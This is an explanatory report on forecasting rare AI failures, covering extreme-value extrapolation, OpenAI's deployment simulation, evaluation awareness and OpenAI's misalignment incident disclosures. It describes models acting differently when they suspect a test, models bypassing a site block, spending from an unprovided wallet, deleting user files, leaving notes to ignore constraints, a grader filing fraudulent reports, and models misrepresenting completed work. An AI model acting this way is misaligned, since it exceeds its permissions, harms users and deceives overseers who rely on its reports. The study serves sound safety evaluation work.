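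1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each of $m$ test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test queries that scored at least as high, which is $1/m$ for the top one, $2/m$ for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, $\log(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$.
5. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in use. Converted back to a probability, the score at that point is the forecast for the riskiest of the $n$ queries.

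The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three general shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this kind of plot. They support this choice with an analogy to how language models improve with training. The analogy is suggestive but not a proof, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

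Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-3}$. On the line, each tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by the same factor, which here is two. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of $10^{-1.5}$, or about 3%, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have $10^{-0.75}$, or about 18%. A developer who asked the first 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen no failure.

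To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely several Claude models of the time were to answer with one particular harmful sentence. They calculated this probability directly from the models' next-token probabilities, so they needed no grader. They then used small sets of queries to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger set was to produce that sentence.

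When forecasting misuse across 90,000 queries from tests of 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sizes, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error over that wider range was a factor of about 50, so forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten often missed by far more.

The method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of cases. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it in 72%. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. Jones and colleagues also forecast what share of queries would routinely trigger the behaviour when the test set contained too few such queries to measure this directly. The gap between the two methods was wider there, with the line typically wrong by a factor of six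 or seven and the bell curve by a factor of thousands.

All of this assumes that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both sets from the same pool. Their results therefore show how well the line extrapolates, but not what happens when users ask for different things or attackers adapt to the model. The larger sets were also at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones, and a popular chatbot receives far more queries than the larger sets contained.

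Ten near misses also can't reveal a kind of failure that the test set doesn't contain. Suppose 1 query in 20,000 is of a type that fails half the time, and the model is fairly safe on everything else. A test of 900 queries has about a 4% chance of including one of that type. If it includes none, the line describes only the other queries, perhaps accurately, and doesn't account for the four or five queries of that type expected among the 90,000 in use.

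### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compare forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with its behaviour in real use. They take recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A third model grades the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as sexual content, lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work, and the share of replies in each category is the forecast. After release, the same grader grades real conversations with the new model.

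The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the simulation and registered a new set in April, the day before anyone on the team inspected the results. The new forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding on the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

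The simulation did best at predicting whether rates would rise or fall. Across the three new releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual hard-prompt tests, which reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 (54%).

Thirteen cases is not many, and only four of them come from the frozen GPT-5.4 forecasts. Much of the gap also comes from one category, extremist content. The hard-prompt tests recorded none from any of the four models, so they never predicted a change. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 out of 10. The extremism results still show how little four clean results can reveal, even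 on prompts chosen to be difficult.

Forecasting the rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. But misbehaviour rates often change little from one model to the next, so a developer could often forecast them well by assuming no change. The simulation did not beat this assumption for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.66) on the measure that Williams and colleagues had preregistered, which scores a forecast by how probable it made the observed counts.

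The table shows some of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
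| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but it also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, and they rose. On the preregistered measure, those two categories nearly cancel out. The simulation's forecast was closer than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed by less. A developer can't tell beforehand which group a category will fall into. However, a method that always predicts no change can never warn of an increase, and developers want forecasts mainly for such warnings.

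### Where the simulation went wrong

The simulation's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low and 7 were too high, and all five that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. Fabricated facts exceeded their forecast by 195 cases per 100,000 replies, a larger absolute miss than calculator hacking. Users are less likely to notice fabricated facts than any other error in the table, because the model presents the invented information as true.

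To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users' messages now came from conversations with the same model, so any remaining gap between simulation and real use had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors remained. They calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main problem was a mismatch, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves users.

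This is encouraging, because engineers can repair software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Tests also have to match the software the model will work with, as well as users' messages, because a model that behaves well with one version of a search tool may misbehave with another. Developers can check for this before release by simulating the use of the current model and comparing the results with its known record.

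Agents are harder to test before release because they may call hundreds of tools that read or change outside systems, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones at first mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the rate expected from guessing, once the imitating model could see the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

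The forecasts became less accurate when the users' messages were old enough. When Williams and colleagues repeated the chat forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This modest loss of accuracy suggests that outside auditors could make rough forecasts without a company's private data.

A more basic difficulty is that the failure rate in use can change within a release. Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions require a constant failure probability, but for a typical category the rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between releases. A forecast that is right in the first week can therefore be wrong in the fifth, even though the model is the same. OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may account for some of the weekly variation.

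### How rare a failure the simulation can find

The method has two reported limits for detecting rare behaviour, and they aren't directly comparable. Williams and colleagues preregistered a threshold of about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. OpenAI's post on the same work says the approach can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate nearly six times lower.

The preregistered threshold is for new kinds of misbehaviour, found by an automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. A kind of misbehaviour that occurs 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so the threshold is

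$$\frac{20}{700{,}000} \approx 0.00286\%.$$

The audit found no new kind of failure. If its assumptions hold, this is good evidence that none was more common than 1 in 35,000. With a sample of 200,000 conversations, the same rule would give a threshold of only 1 in 10,000.

OpenAI's post doesn't show how its figure of 1 in 200,000 was calculated, but the figure matches the sample sizes for the three earlier releases. A behaviour that rare would appear once on average in a sample that size, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all, so 1 in 200,000 is roughly the rate at which a behaviour starts to show up. The larger audit should almost certainly have detected a behaviour that occurred once in 35,000 outputs. At 214 million outputs a day, a rate of 1 in 200,000 would produce about 1,070 cases daily, and 1 in 35,000 would produce about 6,100.

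Both figures depend on a grader or auditor that recognises the misbehaviour, and there is little evidence that the audit does. Williams and colleagues ran it on the simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have caught calculator hacking, but that is a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

Deployment simulation tests whether the grader's findings before release predict its findings afterwards. It can't show how many errors the grader misses, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the measured rate. If the grader misses nine out of ten fabricated facts, it will miss them in both the simulation and real conversations, so the forecast may match the measured rate perfectly while both are ten times too low.

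For many kinds of misbehaviour, the grader relies on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It counts a reply as containing a fabricated fact only if this reasoning shows signs that the fact was made up, so it would miss an invented fact if the model wrote down no doubt about it. Such misses may be becoming more common, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the chain of thought of its newer Astra model can reveal substantially less about misbehaviour.

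OpenAI also looks for problems that have no category yet by having AI judges search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened and check whether the model caused it. This is a poor way to find plausible errors, because a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to be annoyed.

### Models that recognise tests

Results in tests and in use can also differ because the model behaves differently when it identifies a situation as a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test, or its tendency to reason about being in one. The rule of three can fail badly if this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

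Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. Out of 3,000 tests, only about 30 go unrecognised, and there is a 74% chance that the model passes all of those too. If it does, the developer would conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But if the model suspects a test in 5% of real conversations, the true rate in use is 0.95%, more than nine times that limit. Running more tests of the same kind would eventually reveal some failures, but only at about a hundredth of the rate in use.

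Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by showing it complete transcripts and asking which were tests. The model identified about 99% or more of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py.

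How often models thought about being tested without being asked varied much more than how well they recognised a test when asked. In tests for scheming, where a model might covertly pursue its own aims, 26.8% of runs included a statement in GPT-5.2's chain of thought that somebody was evaluating its alignment. The figure was 0.018% in real conversations, 0.007% in simulated ones and zero in four tests of coding and mathematical ability. The problem was concentrated in tests of misconduct, where a change in behaviour would matter most. AI monitors that read the reasoning also judged that awareness of being tested affected the model's decisions more in those tests than in simulated conversations.

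This evidence doesn't show how much more often GPT-5.2 would have misbehaved if it hadn't suspected it was being tested, and it covers only what the model wrote down. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* calls the field "unprepared" for models that are aware they are being evaluated and whose reasoning is opaque.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, but it only covers situations that users have already created. Users rarely give a chatbot the chance to sabotage a safety test or copy itself to another computer. Testers usually have to stage these situations, and staged situations are the easiest for models to detect as tests. Deployment simulation is therefore most convincing for fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chats, and least useful for rare, severe failures.

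### What OpenAI's incident reports add

Some failures became known only after models had acted on real systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models acted against their developers' intentions, and published six. By mid-October there were 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

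In one case, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Its chain of thought included several doubts about whether this was ethical. The automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour, and marked some of the responses correct. On June 26, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September. On October 6, a model acting as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.

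These cases show directly that errors escaped detection, at least for a time. In some of them, graders failed in a way that the statistics don't account for. When the outputs are used in training, a missed error can also make later errors more frequent. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program that overlooks cheating rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again.

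The reports are weaker evidence about customers' experience because several of the first six cases arose in training, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In a separate incident from July, a released model deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage. The summary adds that OpenAI had already warned of potential risks, so the company may have foreseen the kind of failure without knowing how often it would occur.

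No one can calculate a failure rate from any of these reports, because they don't give the total amount of use. In one of them, an unreleased model left itself notes to ignore its normal constraints, and OpenAI found 27 of them. That is a rate of 0.27% if the model wrote 10,000 notes in all, but about 1 in 3.7 million if it wrote 100 million. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that another behaviour occurred "many" times, and that OpenAI gave no figure for a third. Waymo's crash reports are far more informative because the company also publishes its mileage.

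The number of failures is also uncertain. An incident enters the list only if somebody notices it, an employee flags it and OpenAI decides to publish it, so failures that look like normal work are the least likely to appear. For the same reason, the list can't show whether OpenAI's models misbehave more than those of a company that publishes nothing. A longer list next year would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic and should find more incidents even if its models behave as before.

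## Whether errors become less predictable as models improve

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety engineers prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. It therefore matters whether a model's remaining errors become harder to predict as it improves, as people who worry about rare errors often assume. The evidence is mixed, partly because "predictable" can mean three things: that an error recurs whenever the model gets the same input, that people can tell beforehand which tasks will go wrong, or that the model reports low confidence when it is wrong. A model can get better in one of these respects and worse in another.

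### Errors that recur on the same input

Suppose two models each get 10% of answers wrong on a set of 100 questions. The first always fails on the same ten questions, while the second has a 10% chance of failing on each question. A tester who asks each question once finds all of the first model's failures and can warn users about them. The same test of the second model also finds about ten failures, but repeating it would find mostly different ones. The second model's errors are easier to correct, however, because asking again usually gives the right answer.

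Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. They split error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer to a question is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. If answers are simply right or wrong, and the model gets a question wrong a share $w$ of the time, the split is

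$$w = w^2 + w(1-w).$$

Adding up the variance over all the questions and dividing by the total error gives what the paper calls *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model above and 0.9 for the second. With right-or-wrong answers, it is also the chance that a failed attempt would succeed if someone ran it again. (For multiple-choice questions, the paper uses a similar split based on the probabilities of the different options.)

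The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. In one extreme case, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in attempts longer than that question's median than in shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same.

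*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers a different explanation. On many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions, not the models. This is a fair objection to conclusions about how models work, but it matters less to an overseer, who can expect errors to be less repeatable on long tasks either way.

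The effect of model size was less consistent. On general knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of error in larger Qwen3 models when the questions were easy. On the hardest questions, that share stayed flat or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate at every level of difficulty, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Enlarging these networks reduced bias much faster than variance.

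RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* that in most of the experiments, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or fell as models got larger. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship as "inconsistent". RobertM also points out that this share can be very high in a model that makes hardly any errors. Suppose a small model fails on 10 attempts in 100, and 8 of those failures would recur on a rerun. A larger model fails on 2, and 1 would recur. The share of failures that would not recur rises from 20% to 50%, but their number falls from 2 to 1.

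Princeton's results for AI agents show something close to this. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One of their two benchmarks was GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. They ran each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if the result is always the same and 0 if it is an even split. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. (A preprint of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero for every task with mixed results, so its consistency figures were too low.)

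A high consistency score can mean that an agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least and most accurate agents both score 0.84. But the scores can be used to separate one-off failures from recurring ones. If $C$ is an agent's average consistency over five runs, the share of attempts that fail but would succeed on a rerun is about $\tfrac{5}{16}(1-C)$. The table applies this formula to six of the 15 agents, assuming that the accuracy figures come from the same runs.

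| Accuracy on GAIA | Consistency | Failures a rerun would fix, per 100 attempts | Failures that would recur, per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 5.0 | 82.1 |
| 34.4% | 0.58 | 13.1 | 52.5 |
| 54.7% | 0.76 | 7.5 | 37.8 |
| 62.8% | 0.60 | 12.5 | 24.7 |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 5.0 | 26.5 |
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 5.0 | 15.8 |

The most accurate agent has about as many one-off failures as the least accurate, but only a fifth as many recurring ones. One-off failures therefore make up 24% of its failures, compared with 6% for the least accurate agent. Among all 15 agents, the average share is 13% for those with less than 50% accuracy and 21% for the rest. This is some evidence that errors become less repeatable as models improve, but even among the more accurate agents, most failures would happen again.

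The comparison may also be slightly unfair to newer models. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness wherever they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their defaults, which could make them look less consistent than older models. But the researchers also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

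One-off errors are easier to remove than repeated ones when the model can try again. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that majority voting usually left errors more tightly clustered. Voting doesn't help once an agent has already sent a refund or deleted a file.

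### Errors people can anticipate

Even if a model makes the same error every time it gets a particular input, the error is a surprise to people who haven't seen that input tried. To decide what to delegate and what to check, people need to recognise risky tasks they haven't seen before. Difficulty is the obvious guide, and the user in Vafa and colleagues' calculus example relied on it.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, found that difficulty was an imperfect guide to where the models of that time would make errors. The models generally did better on questions that people found easier. But even on the easiest questions, the larger, more instruction-tuned models made some errors, and people could not be relied on to spot them. These models also avoided fewer questions. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, commenting on the study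 for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that they tended to give plausible wrong answers instead.

A model that answers more questions can give both more right answers and more wrong ones. Suppose an old model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 40. The new model gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and declines 5. It is more useful by the usual measure, but it gives 15 more wrong answers, and the user no longer gets a warning on most of the questions the model can't answer. Schellaert argued in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision would not solve this, because people rely too much on models and fail to recognise wrong results.

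Those results are now dated. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples of similar mistakes by models released later in 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes show that the problems had not disappeared, but not how common the problems were.

Newer models still do worse on tasks that look harder. In the Princeton study, every model's accuracy fell on the harder levels of GAIA, which need longer plans and more tools. The types of failure were partly predictable too. The study's other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and an AI judge checked whether agents broke its rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, so a business with little time for checking could check those first. The latest models also broke the rules much less often than earlier ones.

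Reasoning length can also help overseers predict which questions a model will get wrong. Hägele and colleagues found that models were less accurate on questions that took them longer to answer, and that the questions that took one model longer tended to take other models longer too. A question's subject was a much weaker predictor of reasoning length. A developer could therefore use one model's reasoning lengths to choose which of another model's tasks to check. But length can't be used to pick out the wrong attempts at a given question, because long and short attempts at the same question were about equally accurate.

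The effect of wording is harder to anticipate. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that ordinary users write, without changing its meaning. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their original accuracy. The most accurate agent kept 88%, falling from about 79% accuracy to 70%. The newest models generally did a little better than older ones, but a person has no obvious way to tell which harmless rewording will make a task fail.

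Hägele and colleagues cite research suggesting that larger and more capable models increasingly make the same errors. If so, people could use one model's known failures to help predict the next model's. But a second model would be less useful as a check on the first, because the two would be more likely to fail together, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs were.

Neither Rabanser and colleagues nor Hägele and colleagues asked people to predict failures, so none of this directly tests whether people can now do so better than they could in 2024. Bansal and colleagues had workers play a game in which they learned when to accept an AI's answer. Repeating that game with current models on real tasks would be a useful test.

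### Errors the model flags itself

If a model reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, people don't have to work out the pattern of its errors themselves. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, and compared the ratings with the results.

*Calibration* is how well a model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

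Someone deciding what to review needs discrimination, meaning confidence ratings that tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every task. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a reviewer choose what to check, so its errors are as hard to find as Model B's.

Calibration has clearly improved. Older models' confidence was often high on tasks they had failed, while the confidence of recent models, especially Claude models, is much closer to their success rates. On GAIA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 62 percentage points for the least accurate agent, 21 for the most accurate, and 3 for the agent with 68.5% accuracy.

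Discrimination on GAIA hasn't improved in the same way, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent scored 0.57 on discrimination, barely better than guessing, while the least accurate scored 0.73. High accuracy and good discrimination can go together, since an agent with 68.5% accuracy scored 0.80. One possible reason for the weak trend, which the study didn't test, is that models can often correct the mistakes they notice before finishing, so the remaining failures would mostly be ones they didn't notice.

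On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved in recent models, but from a very low starting point. All the agents were severely overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that were even modestly useful for choosing which answers to trust. The results cover only 26 tasks because the researchers excluded 24 others with known benchmark errors.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* combines consistency, robustness and the quality of confidence ratings in one reliability score. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable by this measure. On τ-bench, newer models made small gains.

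Declining to answer is a stronger signal than a low confidence rating, because the user gets no wrong answer to believe. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of, for example, saying that it doesn't know. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is therefore

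$$(1-\text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}.$$

This has the same form as the formula for escaped errors, with the model as its own checker. How many questions a model can answer correctly and how often it guesses on the rest are separate factors. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 67%, but MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that can answer only 10% of questions correctly and guesses on 1% of the rest would be nearly useless as a reference work, but it would get fewer than 1 question in 100 wrong. A model that can answer 67% and guesses on half the rest would get about 16 in 100 wrong.

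A newer model can also guess less often than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. This is a large improvement on the problem that Zhou and colleagues had found getting worse.

A model can give fewer wrong answers even as its hallucination rate rises. If its accuracy rose from 60% to 70% while its hallucination rate rose from 50% to 60%, the share of questions with a wrong answer would fall from 20% to 18%. But when the model didn't answer correctly, it would be more likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

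## How often plausible errors get past human and AI checkers

When a model makes a mistake without flagging it, a person or another program has to catch it. Developers can fix only the mistakes that somebody notices, so mistakes that look like correct work tend to make up a growing share of those that remain.

### How checking selects for plausible errors

Suppose a system makes 100 kinds of error, each once a week. Ninety are obvious, and checkers catch them 95% of the time. The other ten are plausible, and checkers catch them 20% of the time. In an average week, checkers catch 87.5 errors and miss 12.5. The developer then trains the system so that it never repeats an error the checkers caught that week.

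That leaves 4.5 obvious kinds of error, which checkers missed by chance, and 8 plausible kinds. Checkers now catch only 47% of errors, but the number they miss falls from 12.5 a week to about 6.6. The table shows two more rounds.

| Rounds of training | Errors a week | Plausible share | Detection rate | Escaped errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 64% | 47% | 6.6 |
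| 2 | 6.6 | 97% | 23% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 99.8% | 20% | 4.1 |

The checkers are as good at catching each kind of error as they were at the start, and fewer errors escape after every round. But the detection rate falls, so a manager who tracked only that rate might think the checkers had become careless.

This holds for any mix of errors. If checkers miss error $i$ with probability $m_i$, the expected number of escapes before training is $\sum m_i$. Each error survives training with probability $m_i$ and then escapes with probability $m_i$, so the expected number afterwards is $\sum m_i^2$. This total can't be larger than the first, because no miss rate exceeds 1. But the average miss rate among surviving errors is $\sum m_i^2 / \sum m_i$, which is higher than before unless all errors were equally hard to catch.

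Selection therefore makes the remaining errors harder to catch, but it doesn't increase the number that escape. That number rises only if something else changes. If the first round of training also creates eight new kinds of plausible error, the system makes 20.5 errors a week, about a fifth of the original number, but 13 of them escape. If people instead respond to the improvement by using the system twice as much, about 13.2 escape each week.

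If training removes every error the checkers caught, weaker checking alone can't let more errors through than before. The 12.5 errors left are the ones that used to escape, so even with no checking, only those 12.5 would get through. But if training removes only half of the caught errors, about 56 are left, and careless checkers could easily let through more than 12.5 of them.

### Errors planted in papers and medical notes

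In a test reported in *To Err Is Human*, an AI checker built on GPT-5 missed 40% of 90 planted mistakes. Researchers had made three copies of each of five of their own published papers and put six mistakes into every copy, ranging from simple miscalculations to errors in advanced mathematical definitions. The checker found 61.9% of the mistakes in tables and figures and 55.9% of those in ordinary text, and the rates for formulas and cross-references were not much further apart.

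To measure false alarms, the researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that the checker flagged in 60 other published papers, and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). They picked papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, so its flags may be less reliable in other papers.

These two figures give a rough estimate of how many mistakes papers contain. Across 2,500 papers, the checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, of which about 3.9 would be real. If it finds 60% of natural mistakes, as it did of planted ones, the average paper contains about 6.5. If it finds only 30%, the average is about 13. Mistakes in published papers have already got past the authors and peer reviewers, so they are probably harder for people to notice than planted ones, though not necessarily harder for an AI checker.

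An experimenter can also choose how hard planted errors are to catch. Litvak's first set of errors in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) was so basic that AI models immediately did too well for the test to be useful. Litvak replaced it with 100 harder errors in ten psychology papers, some made by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. The score of 71 therefore depends on Litvak's choice of errors as well as the model's ability.

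Together, the systems caught 93 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one of these, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements that the study was registered in advance and that its authors had reported every measure. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely these errors resemble natural ones. One possible correction is to weight each type of error by how often checkers miss it. If they catch 10% of one type, there should be about ten times as many as they find. This fails for the types that matter most here, those that checkers never catch, because there is no count to multiply.

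Omissions are also a serious problem in the medical notes that AI scribes write. They made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors in three published audits cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single planted error, and had eight versions of an AI judge compare them with the transcript of the consultation. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

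Omissions are harder for the judge to catch than added errors because the note contains no sentence to check against the transcript. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the AI list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. The table shows how often three methods flagged a note when given it on its own, as they would be in a hospital.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
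|---|---|---|
| Score the note for accuracy and completeness, averaged over eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts and check each one, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List the facts and check each one, in a single step | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the most sensitive method missed nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission. Both list-based methods failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact under another heading. This is common in real notes, which repeat facts so often that 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of one failed. Omissions that leave no trace are therefore convenient for an experiment but not typical. When Fox and colleagues moved to notes from commercial scribes, the thresholds they had set on the planted errors no longer worked.

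Doctors, by contrast, may miss factual errors about as often as omissions. Fox and colleagues cite another planted-error study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is loose.

AI checkers can be nearly perfect when they can see the evidence against a wrong answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, had five models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. On average, they caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations, even when the text falsely claimed that someone had verified the broken requirement. Longer accounts of careful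 checking made some of the models more suspicious. One rejected 58% of good recommendations when they had no explanation and 96% when they had the most elaborate one. So a confident explanation doesn't necessarily make an error plausible to an AI checker, at least when the checker doesn't have to search for the evidence.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

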